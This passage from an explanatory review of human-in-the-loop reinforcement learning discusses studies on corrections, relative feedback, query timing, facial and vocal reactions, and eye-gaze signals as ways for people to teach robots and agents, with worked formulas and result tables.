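A perfectly informed teacher would therefore look barely better than one who guessed. The locations of the errors support this explanation. Advisers were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while the accuracy of judgements varied across the track with no obvious pattern.

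Much of the advantage of advice in this experiment may therefore come from easier credit assignment. A program that allowed for delay, as TAMER does, might narrow the gap. The task also favours advice because a simple rule solves it, which is to keep accelerating in the direction of travel. Naming the best movement for each joint of a robot arm would be much harder than saying whether the arm had come too close to a bottle. The sample is also small, as participants gave advice or judgements on about nine steps each, or roughly 180 in total.

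### Changing what the agent does

When correcting an agent, the teacher starts from an action the agent has already proposed, and so doesn't need to name the best action from scratch. The 2021 survey *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* describes corrections that range from adjusting a robot's grip to pushing its arm off the intended path, as in work by Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues from 2017.

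A program can treat a push as a preference for the bent path, which follows the push, over the planned one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Larian and colleagues' proofs, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to this one preference (with β = 1) gives the update

w ← w + α(1 − P)[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here w is the list of weights, Φ lists each path's feature totals, α is the step size and P is the probability the program assigned to the person's choice before the push. A push changes the weights more when P is low.

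For example, suppose an arm's program gives clearance a weight of 0.1 per centimetre and time a weight of −1 per second (the numbers are invented). The planned path passes 4 cm from a bottle and takes 5 seconds, for a reward of −4.6. The person pushes the arm, and the bent path passes 12 cm from the bottle and takes 6 seconds, for a slightly lower reward of −4.8, which gives P = 0.45. With α = 0.01, the weight on clearance rises to 0.144 and the weight on time changes to about −0.99. The bent path now has the higher reward.

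Because the push changed the weights, the arm will also keep further away from other obstacles. An arm that only yielded to the push would return to its old path, and the person would have to push it again at the next bottle. But a push can also change weights the person didn't mean to change. If it also lifts the can by 5 cm, and height is one of the features, the program will infer that the person prefers the can higher.

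Pushing also requires someone to stand next to the robot, watch it constantly and decide when to intervene and where to move it. *CueLearner* uses a simpler correction called relative feedback. The teacher says only which way the last action should change, such as "more to the left", without having to judge by how much.

A neural network, φ, learns to predict these corrections from the state and the proposed action. During training, the program applies the predicted correction repeatedly:

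a ← a + φ(s,a)

If a robot proposes a heading 50 degrees too far to the right, and each correction turns it 20 degrees left, the first two corrections reduce the error to 30 and then 10 degrees. The process stops when the predicted corrections become very small or the program reaches its repetition limit. Because the network predicts corrections in place of the teacher, a few hundred labels can guide the robot in many states the teacher never saw. The corrections affect how the robot explores, and it uses them only in every second attempt so that it also learns from its own choices.

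With simulated teachers, relative feedback needed about a fifth as many labels as good-or-bad judgements to achieve the same improvement in billiards, and almost a tenth as many in a navigation task. About 350 to 500 labels were enough for a four-legged robot to learn to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels in this task, probably because walking roughly towards the goal worked well and was easy to learn from a few examples. In billiards, relative feedback did as well as demonstrations or slightly better.

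Relative feedback worked best for small changes to an existing policy. When a sensor was misaligned by 15 degrees, the robot's success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 labels raised it to 82. In a very different building, where the robot needed large changes of direction, the corrections did not help and sometimes increased collisions.

For the test on a real robot, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They watched the robot in simulation and chose whether its direction was right, should turn clockwise or should turn counterclockwise. They collected 500 labels in less than 40 minutes, or under five seconds each, and the trained robot then crossed real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. If good-or-bad judgements took as long to give and the navigation task needed ten times as many, the teaching would take more than six hours. No outside volunteers took part, so someone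 unfamiliar with the method could take longer.

### Deciding when and what to ask

Asking fewer questions also saves a teacher's time. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which constant questions bored and frustrated teachers, and some lost track of what they were teaching.

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) tested SPARQ, a rule that has an agent ask for help only when its learning stalls. The agent tracks a measure of progress, such as the average return or the distance to the goal, and asks for help if this measure gets clearly worse or has not improved for a set number of steps. After each request, it has to wait before asking again, and it stops asking when it has used up a fixed budget.

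The task was to make a simulated robot arm pick up a cube. When the arm asked for help, a program supplied the action to take. No people answered questions in this experiment. The results after 50,000 steps were:

| When the arm asked | Success rate | Share of question budget used | Return after subtracting the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
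| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ asked half as many questions as the agent that always asked, and succeeded as often. But asking at random saved slightly more questions with the same success, so the savings don't show that stalled progress is a good time to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They argue that SPARQ's steadier rate of questions would be less tiring for a person, but the test used a simulated teacher, so it cannot establish this.

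The agent also has to decide what to ask. A common measure is information gain, the expected fall in the program's uncertainty about the person's goal:

gain = H(goal) − expected H(goal | answer)

H is entropy, measured in bits. In the earlier example, the arm's owner is equally likely to care more about clearance or speed, and chooses between a wide detour and a route close to the bottle. The program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. With β = 1, the answer would reduce this to about 0.70 bits on average, so the question provides about 0.30 bits of information. A question about two equally wide detours would provide none if both routes had the same reward under either goal.

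The same calculation can compare different kinds of question. In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2024) let an agent choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad judgements, based on which it expected to be most informative. The agent learned faster and more robustly when it had this wider choice. However, a plausible rule for choosing questions can be worse than no rule, as shown by Christiano and colleagues' mixed results with disagreement, which they call a crude approximation to uncertainty. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) also concludes that how to choose comparisons needs more research.

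### Time and effort per signal

Information gain per question ignores how long the answer takes and how tiring it is to give. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured both for several signals given by the same people. Half of their 144 online participants worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with captions for photographs. Each person gave four kinds of signal, five times each, in varying orders. In the lander task, they:

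- landed the craft themselves, using the keyboard
- gave a recorded flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- chose the better of two flights
- marked the best part of a flight with a slider.

The caption task used equivalent kinds of feedback, such as typing a caption or choosing the better of two. Participants rated their mental effort, frustration and confidence, and the researchers timed their answers. Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions would suggest that the main task was taking more of their attention.

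In both tasks, people rated marking the best part as the hardest and most frustrating signal to give. It also took them the longest and was their least favourite. In the lander task, choosing between two flights took longer than either landing the craft or judging one flight, and people rated it harder than judging one flight. They were also less confident in their choices than in their landings or their thumbs-up and thumbs-down judgements.

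The reaction times did not fit these ratings. In the caption task, people reacted to the circle fastest while marking the best part, although they said this took the most effort. Koppol and colleagues suggest the longer task gave them more chances to notice the circle. In the lander task, people reacted more slowly while flying than while judging one flight, so a demonstration may have taken more attention than they realised.

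These findings seem to conflict with Christiano and colleagues' view that comparisons are easier to give than scores, but the alternatives to comparison were different. Christiano's was a number on a scale, which people must apply consistently, while Koppol's was a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A comparison also requires watching two clips, which takes less time when the clips are short. This may be why Christiano's contractors could answer in three to five seconds.

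The study measured how demanding each signal was for the teacher, but not how much an agent would learn from it, because no agent learned from the answers. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, since someone can feel confident about a bad landing. The results are also of little use for understanding how people teach by pushing a robot arm, because marking the best part of a flight doesn't change the flight the way a push changes the arm's motion.

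Timings from separate experiments allow a rough estimate of how much information people could send per second. The figures below are upper limits that assume people make no mistakes, give each possible answer equally often and never call two clips equal.

| Signal | Time per signal | Most information per signal | Most information per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two clips (Christiano and colleagues) | 3 to 5 seconds | 1 bit | 0.2 to 0.33 bits |
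| Clockwise, counterclockwise or already right (*CueLearner*) | just under 5 seconds | 1.6 bits | about 0.33 bits |
| "Good" or "bad" in the bowling game (Warnell and colleagues) | about 0.9 seconds | 1 bit | about 1.1 bits |

In practice, the button would lose much of the advantage that makes it the fastest way to teach on these figures. A trainer who presses "good" five times during one good throw has given little more than one judgement, and the program still has to work out which movement the praise was for. A choice between clips refers to the behaviour in two specific clips, and the program can select clips for which the answer would be useful.

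Demonstrations may be an efficient way to teach an agent that is easy to control. In Larian and colleagues' simulations, one demonstration gave more information about the goal than one comparison, and Koppol's participants could land the craft in less time than they took to compare two flights. The lander had only four possible actions, though. If demonstrating a route with a robot arm took 20 seconds and supplied 1 bit, while a comparison took 4 seconds and supplied 0.3 bits, a program that chose by information per question would select the demonstration, even though comparisons would supply more information per second (0.075 bits against 0.05).

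Effort would be harder to include in such a calculation, because it depends on the task as well as the signal. Koppol's participants liked demonstrating best of the four signals when they flew the lander. But when demonstrating meant writing a caption, they preferred both judging a caption and choosing between two to writing one.

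## Experiments that read faces and voices

Giving comparisons, advice or corrections takes a moment of the teacher's attention, but grimacing at a robot's mistake may not, because the person would have done it anyway. To learn from a grimace, an agent needs a decoder that infers from facial movements which events people liked.

### A taxi that set its viewers' pay

Cui and colleagues built their EMPATHIC framework to train such a decoder on people who did not know they were teaching. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car.

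Participants started with $12 in poker chips, which they exchanged for a gift card at the end. They paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and after each session the researchers added or removed chips according to the taxi's earnings. Because participants' pay depended on known rewards, the researchers could label each reaction with the reward that had probably caused it.

The taxi did not learn during these sessions. It chose at random which kind of object to drive towards, with a 10 per cent chance of choosing again at each step. Cui and colleagues expected these sudden changes to provoke more reactions.

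The six authors first tried to read the faces themselves. Each watched one recording of every participant beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random guesses average 0. The authors averaged 0.21, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or about 78 per cent of pairs, and was the only one who clearly beat chance. Another scored below zero. The faces revealed something about the rewards, but even attentive people who knew what to look for often missed it.

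### From video to a reward ranking

The decoder turns a video into probabilities in four steps:

1. OpenFace, a program for analysing faces, measures the position of the head and the movements of parts of the face, such as the eyebrows and lips, in each of 30 frames per second.
2. The decoder subtracts the head's recent average position and looks for regular back-and-forth movement, which reveals nods and shakes.
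3. It merges neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement, so that brief expressions are not lost.
4. A neural network takes 13 merged frames, starting at the event, and gives a probability for each of the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5.

Two of the researchers marked seven gestures, such as frowns and pouts, in the video, and the network was also trained to predict these marks. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could later try the same decoder on a different task.

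The next step combines reactions to several events. There are six ways to match three kinds of object with three rewards, and the program starts by giving each of these rankings a probability of 1/6. It then updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here m is a ranking, q is the event and x is the person's reaction. The program multiplies each ranking's probability by the probability the network assigns to the reward that the ranking gives to that object.

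As an invented example, suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and the network gives probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.2 for −1 and 0.3 for −5. The taxi then hits a parked car, and the network gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the same values. The correct ranking scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that gives +6 to parked cars and −1 to passengers scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After rescaling, the probability of the correct ranking has risen from 17 to 36 per cent, although neither reading was reliable alone. However, if a person smiles whenever the taxi crashes, those smiles will consistently mislead the program.

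### How well the decoder worked

Cui and colleagues held back one session from each participant as a test. The decoder's rankings for these sessions beat chance (p = 0.0024), even when the researchers left the hand-marked gestures out of the training (p = 0.021). But the decoder had been trained on other recordings of the same people. In a separate comparison, it generally did badly on the participants whom the researchers had also found hard to read, so some people may show little on their faces.

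It was easier to tell good events from bad ones than bad from very bad. People's gestures around a $1 loss and a $5 loss were very similar. The researchers also trained networks to predict an action's Q-value or advantage, but on new data these never did better than guessing the average. Cui and colleagues suspect that the face hardly changes from one step to the next, while the correct value can change a lot. The decoder could therefore estimate how someone felt about a crash, but not how good the turns leading to it were.

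In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi that used their facial reactions to update the probability of each ranking and drove according to the most probable one. It earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the ranking rated most probable at the end was one that leads to optimal behaviour. The researchers ran this test informally during the COVID-19 pandemic, with friends at home. The friends were unpaid and had not practised driving the taxi, which may have weakened their reactions.

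Ten sessions are enough to show that an effect exists, but too few to show how large it is. Two of the six rankings put passengers first, which is enough for the taxi to drive well. Guessing would therefore succeed in about a third of sessions, and would produce seven or more successes out of ten only about 2 per cent of the time. But the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The program settled firmly on rankings that put passengers first in only three sessions.

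The researchers also tested the decoder on a real robot arm that sorted drinks cans from other objects. Fourteen of the original participants watched it, earning $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and losing $1 for each wrong item. The decoder, simplified to separate only positive from negative reactions, gave each of eight arm movements an average score across its viewers. The ranking by these scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034). That is a good result for a decoder trained on a taxi game, but eight movements is a small sample. Averaging over many viewers also removes noise that would affect a robot with one owner.

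The live test introduced new people and the robot test introduced a new task, but a household robot would have to cope with both at once. The taxi's program also had only six possible rankings to choose from, and it already had a method for driving well once it had picked one. Learning how far a robot arm should stay from a bottle would be much harder. The researchers did not compare faces with button presses, so the experiment does not show how much effort reading faces would save.

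These samples suggest that unprompted facial reactions contain usable information about rewards when viewers are attentive and have something at stake. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

### Asking people to teach with their faces

In several earlier experiments, people made faces on purpose, which makes the signal explicit. In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), one well-trained user taught a simulated gripper which grip to use on each object, a problem taken from prosthetic arms. The user made their expressions as clear as possible and pressed a button to reject a grip, which gave the agent a reward of −5. The agent tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. It learned from the button presses which expressions tended to come before a rejection, since nobody had programmed in what a smile meant.

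In the hardest test, every object was new. Over 15 objects, the user pressed the button 137 times on average with the face-reading agent, compared with 624 times with an agent that learned from the button alone. But the face-reading agent had not learned which grip suited which object, because its only input was the user's face. It switched grips until the user looked pleased and then reached for the object, so the user would have to keep making faces for as long as they used the gripper. The test was also particularly hard for the button-only agent, which identified each object by an arbitrary label and so could not apply what it learned about one object to the next. With only two grips to choose from, the button-only agent did better.

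In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues instead fixed the meaning of each expression in advance. Their program sorted a viewer's face into one of eight categories and counted happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The agent learned one estimate from the task reward and another from human feedback, as in TAMER, and chose the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on human feedback shrank by 0.01 per cent at each step, halving about every 6,900 steps, so feedback could speed up early exploration without distorting the final policy.

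With this method, a small wheeled robot learned to find its way through a real maze, even though the program confused positive and negative feedback about 15 per cent of the time. At that error rate, an expression carries at most about 0.39 bits of information. This demonstration had no other agent for comparison, and the comparisons between algorithms all used programs as observers. When the simulated feedback came late, adding it to the reward no longer helped, but DQN-TAMER still did better than the other methods.

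The largest experiment took place at a science museum in Amsterdam. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues asked 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros, and got usable data from 498. Visitors spent up to 15 minutes pressing keys for "good" and "bad". The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would also train the agent, but every agent learned only from the keys. Some visitors saw a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends who were training agents in the same room.

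Afterwards, the researchers trained a decoder to tell from two seconds of video around each key press whether the press was positive or negative. They tested it on people whose faces it had not learned from, where guessing would be right about half the time:

| Group | Decoder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told to use their faces as well | 70% |
| Saw the leaderboard | 73% |
| Told to use their faces and saw the leaderboard | 78% |

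Visitors who knew that their expressions were meant to teach the agent moved their mouths more. The leaderboard improved accuracy at least as much, even though nobody asked visitors to be expressive. The payments in Cui's experiment may have worked similarly, by making people care about the outcome.

To test whether an agent could learn from faces alone, Li and colleagues replaced the recorded key presses with the decoder's predictions. In the first three groups, agents trained this way did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth group, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on error-free labels of the same kind. Both scores are low for a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level.

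The replay was also easier than live teaching because the decoder examined a face only when the visitor had pressed a key, which marked when the person was reacting to the game. With live video, the program would also have to detect when someone was smiling at something other than the game. Li and colleagues therefore considered their method not yet ready for live training.

### Predicted smiles as a guide to exploration

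A decoder needs a person in front of the camera. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) removed this requirement in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* by predicting when a person would smile. They recorded five people, who were told only to explore, driving a simulated vehicle around a maze for an average of 11 minutes each. They then trained a network to predict the probability of a smile from the driver's view of the maze.

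A second network had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. To choose among five steering angles, the program combined the two:

a = the action with the highest f(x,a) + γh(x,a)

Here f is the imitation network's probability for an action, h is the predicted smile and γ is a weight, set to 6. Suppose the imitation network gives 0.5 to driving straight on and 0.4 to turning left, and the predicted smiles are 0.02 and 0.05 respectively. The totals are 0.62 and 0.70, so the vehicle turns left.

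Zadok and colleagues ran each policy for 2,000 seconds and restarted the vehicle at a random point after every collision. They also tested a reward from earlier work that imitates the body's stress response.

| Policy | Average time before a collision | Average area covered | Area per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 s | 108 m² | 14.2 m² |
| Imitation only | 52.9 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² |
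| Imitation and predicted stress | 87.6 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 79.8 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² |

Predicted smiles increased the area covered per run by almost half compared with imitation alone. The area covered per second fell slightly, so the vehicle explored more because it crashed less often. The researchers present smiles as a sign of curiosity and enjoyment, but the network may have learned only that drivers smiled more when the road ahead was clear. Comparing predicted smiles with a reward for open space would help separate these explanations. With only five drivers, it is also hard to know how well the predictions would apply to other people.

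### Tone of voice

An agent could use prosody, the loudness, pitch and rhythm of speech, to judge how strongly someone means "no". Most experiments with spoken feedback have ignored it. One from 2010, for example, scored "excellent" as +50 and "terrible" as −50, however the person said them. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception, an earlier robot that used three measurements of a tutor's tone of voice to learn which style of waving the tutor liked best.

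Knierim and colleagues asked 14 people to guide a robot through a variant of Cui's taxi game using only the words "yes" and "no". They told these teachers that the robot would respond to how they spoke and asked them to talk as if to a two-year-old, so their tone was at least partly deliberate. Another participant, who did not know the goal of the game, secretly steered the robot by listening to the teacher.

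Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes", but that adds little because the program already recognizes the word. Tone would be more useful if it showed how good or bad a move was. Loudness correlated significantly with a move's advantage for only three teachers, and for one of them the correlation ran in the opposite direction. Across all 14, the relationship was not significant (p = 0.23), and pitch was no better.

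The researchers then replayed four of the sessions to a TAMER agent. They chose these four because the recordings had no gaps. Adding tone to the words significantly improved the agent's learning for three of the four teachers, but not for the group as a whole.

In a second experiment, a single person said "yes" and "no" while playing three Atari games for ten minutes each. A higher-pitched "yes" tended to go with higher rewards and a higher-pitched "no" with lower ones, though not significantly in Ms. Pac-Man. Agents that learned from the recordings with sound scored higher in all three games than agents that learned without it. In Space Invaders, the average score was 1,781 with sound and 1,235 without. But the sound included both the words and their pitch, so the improvement may have come entirely from the words, which leaves little evidence that tone of voice helps an agent learn.

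### Why faces are hard to interpret

Arakawa's robot counted every happy face as praise. In Cui's recordings, smiles made up a large share of all gestures but barely distinguished good events from bad ones. People also smile when they are amused or frustrated. Frowns and nods were more informative. Frowns tended to begin about a second and a half after a bad event, and nods about as long after a good one.

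One solution is to learn what expressions mean from data, as Cui and Veeriah did. But Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) point out in *REACT* that similar expressions can have different meanings in different cultures and situations, so what a decoder learns in one setting may be wrong in another. The problem is smaller when the expression is close to the goal. Li and colleagues describe robots that adapted their jokes to an audience's laughs and smiles, and a robot tutor that spent two months with 34 preschool children and used their expressions to adjust how it motivated each child.

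People also differ in how much they show. Cui and colleagues expect one decoder to be useful for everyone but think fitting it to each person would work better. Newer studies suggest the same, although they aim to detect a robot's errors rather than train an agent. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used a neck-worn camera to record 25 people as they watched videos of humans and robots making mistakes. Their decoder worked especially well when it had already been trained on data from the same person. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success within individuals but includes no test on new people. A review cited in *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions* (2024) found that automated face reading often transfers poorly to new settings.

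Fitting a decoder to each person takes some of the effort that implicit feedback was supposed to save. Parreira's participants spent about five minutes copying head movements and expressions before the experiment began. Researchers are still collecting data on such reactions. *RFM-HRI* (2026), for example, is a dataset of reactions to a medical robot's failures. Others are trying different signals. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses mouse movements and webcam gaze to train language models.

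Attention is another problem, because Cui's participants had little to look at except the taxi, whereas people at home are usually busy with something else. Even people working with a robot may react less over time. Candon and colleagues recorded 72 people playing six games of Space Invaders with a robot teammate. When the robot came over to their side of the screen to help, the players' faces were more active in the third and fourth games than in the last two. The robot also came over less often in the last two games, so the change may not be due to time alone. Expressions also faded, but only slightly, among 40 people photographed by a robot.

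An agent that ignores this trend could mistake familiarity for disapproval or indifference. Candon and colleagues suggest that decoders should consider the history of the interaction. Akalin and Loutfi add that social signals may change slowly, which would delay learning.

Finally, people who know a camera is reading their faces may perform for it. Li's results suggest performing can make expressions easier to decode, but a deliberate smile takes effort, just as a button press does. People could also deliberately mislead the agent. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that learns from reactions in busy corridors, where one person's false signals could cause trouble for everyone else. To limit performing in their own experiment, they explained the purpose of the recordings only at the end. A company that asks customers for permission to read their faces would have to explain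 the purpose at the start.

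## Experiments that record where people look

A grimace can show that someone disliked what a robot arm just did, but not which part of the scene they were reacting to. Gaze can help identify what they were responding to. If a person steering the arm towards a can glances at a bottle before going round it, the glance suggests that the bottle affected their decision, but doesn't show whether the arm then passed at a comfortable distance. Researchers therefore mostly use gaze to show an agent where to look, and use another signal, usually a demonstration, to show it what to do.

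Most of this work uses imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded behaviour, rather than reinforcement learning. The simplest kind, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the current image. The agent gets no reward and does not explore.

A cloned agent can easily learn to act on the wrong cue, an error called causal confusion. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with a brake light on its dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver brakes in the recordings, so a network can learn to brake when it sees the light and ignore the traffic signals. The driver was probably looking at the traffic signals, so a record of the driver's gaze could help correct the error.

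### From eye movements to a gaze map

An eye tracker estimates which point a person is looking at, often hundreds of times a second. Some trackers sit under a monitor, while others are built into glasses or a virtual-reality headset. The eyes pause on one spot and then jump to the next, and each pause is called a fixation. People see fine detail only near the centre of their vision, so they usually look straight at whatever they need to examine.

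A program can turn these fixations into a gaze map, a grid of numbers laid over the image. It places a small bell-shaped bump on each fixation, adds up the bumps and rescales the grid so that its values sum to 1.

### Gaze as an extra input

Much of the early work used *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of people playing Atari games. Four amateur players spent 117 hours on 20 games, producing nearly 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples. The game waited at each frame until the player pressed a key. At full speed, players would have taken about a quarter of a second to react, so each action would have been paired with an image some 15 frames too late. The pauses also gave players time to look at everything they needed to see.

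Zhang and colleagues used the recordings to train agents with a method called AGIL, a form of imitation learning:

1. A network learns to predict the players' gaze map from four successive game images.
2. The program multiplies the current image by the predicted map, which darkens the areas a player would probably ignore.
3. One branch of the policy network processes the original image, and a second branch processes the darkened one.
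4. The program averages the two branches' outputs to predict the player's action.

Because the gaze map is predicted, the trained agent can play without a person present. It scored higher than an agent cloned without gaze in 19 of the 20 games, with an average improvement of 115 per cent. About half of that average comes from Breakout, where the score rose by 1,138 per cent, while in Space Invaders it rose by less than 1 per cent.

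Some of the improvement did not come from gaze. Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, gave the second branch another copy of the original image instead of the darkened one. The agent still did better than ordinary cloning, probably because a network with two branches has more parameters.

### Penalising a network for overlooking something

Saran and Short's own method adds no second branch and needs gaze only during training. It compares the gaze map, g, with a map of how strongly the network responds to each part of the image, f, also rescaled to sum to 1:

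gaze loss = Σ g log(g / f)

The sum runs over all parts of the image. Training then minimises

total loss = −(1 − α) log π(a|s) + α × gaze loss

The first term penalises the network for giving the player's action a low probability, and α sets how much the gaze counts.

Suppose a Breakout player looks at the ball 80 per cent of the time and at the paddle 20 per cent, while the network's response is split 10 per cent on the ball, 40 per cent on the paddle and 50 per cent on the background. With natural logarithms, the gaze loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 1.52. If the response shifts to 50 per cent on the ball, 20 per cent on the paddle and 30 per cent on the background, the loss falls to about 0.38.

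The background adds nothing to the sum because g is zero there. Saran and Short wanted this because people can pay attention to things without looking at them, so a region they never looked at may still matter. But the network's responses have to sum to 1, so any response to the background leaves less for the ball and indirectly raises the loss.

With 15 minutes of play per game, the gaze loss improved on ordinary cloning by 95 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for AGIL. With 300 minutes, the gaze loss still gave an 86 per cent improvement.

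Saran and Short also tried the loss in a method that includes reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model on pairs of recorded games, ranked by score, then used it to train a new agent. Adding gaze to the reward model's training improved results in 15 of 20 games. The average improvement was 390 per cent, with a standard error of 204 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

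Other reinforcement-learning studies use predicted gaze or none. *Fast Human Attention Prediction for Fixation-guided Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) trains a simulated flying robot to point its camera where a model predicts people would look. In *Gaze on the Prize* (2025), the agent learns what to attend to from its own returns, without human gaze. None of these experiments has a person watch the agent learn while it learns from that person's gaze.

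### Newer driving and robot experiments

Banayeeanzade and colleagues retested the older methods on 1,160 minutes of new recordings from 15 Atari games. They also made a harder version in which the training images displayed the player's previous action, a misleading clue like the brake light. Their method, GABRIL, penalises a network for failing to respond to areas players looked at and for responding to areas they ignored. They compared it with OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze data.

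| Method | Average gain over cloning | Gain with the misleading clue |
|---|---|---|
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Saran and Short's gaze loss | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO, without gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The large gains from the older methods almost disappeared. In the normal games, hiding objects worked as well as GABRIL and needed no eye tracker. Gaze had a clearer advantage when the images contained a misleading clue. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on cloning by about 8 per cent on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. However, the researchers chose driving tasks with a high risk of causal confusion, so the gain on ordinary driving may be smaller.

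The largest of the recent robot experiments also uses imitation learning. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people operate a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. During training, a loss of the same form as Saran and Short's pulled the model's attention towards where the operators had looked.

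Over 18 tasks, with 100 attempts at each, the average success rate rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent, and every task improved. Both versions of the policy had learned from the same demonstrations. On six of the tasks, the researchers also varied the source and weight of the gaze signal:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| No gaze | 59.5% |
| Gaze guessed by an existing model | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
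| Recorded gaze with a very high weight | 38.0% |

Guessing where operators look, without tracking their eyes, provided more than half of the improvement. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) applies the same idea by using a vision-language model to mark the important parts of an image.

Gaze can also reduce the computation a policy needs. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained an imitation policy to predict where the operator would look and to process only that area in fine detail, which cut the computation needed for vision by 94 per cent. In simulation, the policy performed better with distracting objects present than one that processed the whole image in fine detail. Results on a real robot were mixed. With distractors present, the policy dropped a ball through a hoop in 56 per cent of attempts, compared with 48 per cent for the full-detail policy. However, it inserted a toothbrush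 into a hole in only 14 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the full-detail policy.

### Working out which object someone means

Suppose a person guides the arm to put the can down between the bottle and the cereal box. They may want it next to the bottle or next to the box, and the movement fits both goals equally well. Their gaze can help the program decide:

1. The program lists the goals that fit the demonstration.
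2. It estimates how often people look at each object under each goal.
3. It updates the probability of each goal after every fixation.

If 60 per cent of people's fixations fall on the object they have in mind and 20 per cent on the other one (invented figures), each look at the bottle triples the odds that the person means it. Two looks raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. The second look should count for less if the person is checking the same object again.

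Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, studied the gaze of people who taught a robot by moving its arm or making a video. Adding gaze data improved recognition of the steps in a task by up to 6 per cent. In a simpler task, it improved the inferred reward and the resulting policy by up to 67 per cent. The researchers present both uses of gaze as proofs of concept.

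Gaze can show which object a person means by an instruction such as "pick that up" in the same way. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes GAMMA, a system that uses gaze from augmented-reality glasses to identify the target object and then runs a ready-made skill. Gaze2Act itself feeds the person's gaze to the robot's policy continuously during training and use, so the user has to keep wearing or facing an eye tracker.

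### Gaze on text

When people read, the time they spend on each word can reveal something about how they process the text. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used this idea to improve reward models for chatbots. Their method, GazeReward, works on gaze that a model predicts, and nobody's eyes were on the chatbot answers it scores:

1. A model trained on earlier recordings of people reading predicts, for example, how long a reader would look at each word of an answer.
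2. A small network converts these predictions into the numerical form that the reward model uses for words.
3. The reward model receives them together with the text and learns from preference comparisons in the usual way.

The researchers measured how often three reward models gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred. On the OASST1 dataset, accuracy rose from about 66 per cent to between 70 and 72 per cent with the best version of each model. On HelpSteer2, it rose from between 53 and 55 per cent to between 59 and 62. The paper's headline gain of "over 10%" is relative. For example, an increase from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent is 9.1 percentage points, or 17 per cent of the starting figure. The test sets were small, so even the largest gain on OASST1 was only about 25 more correct choices out of 416.

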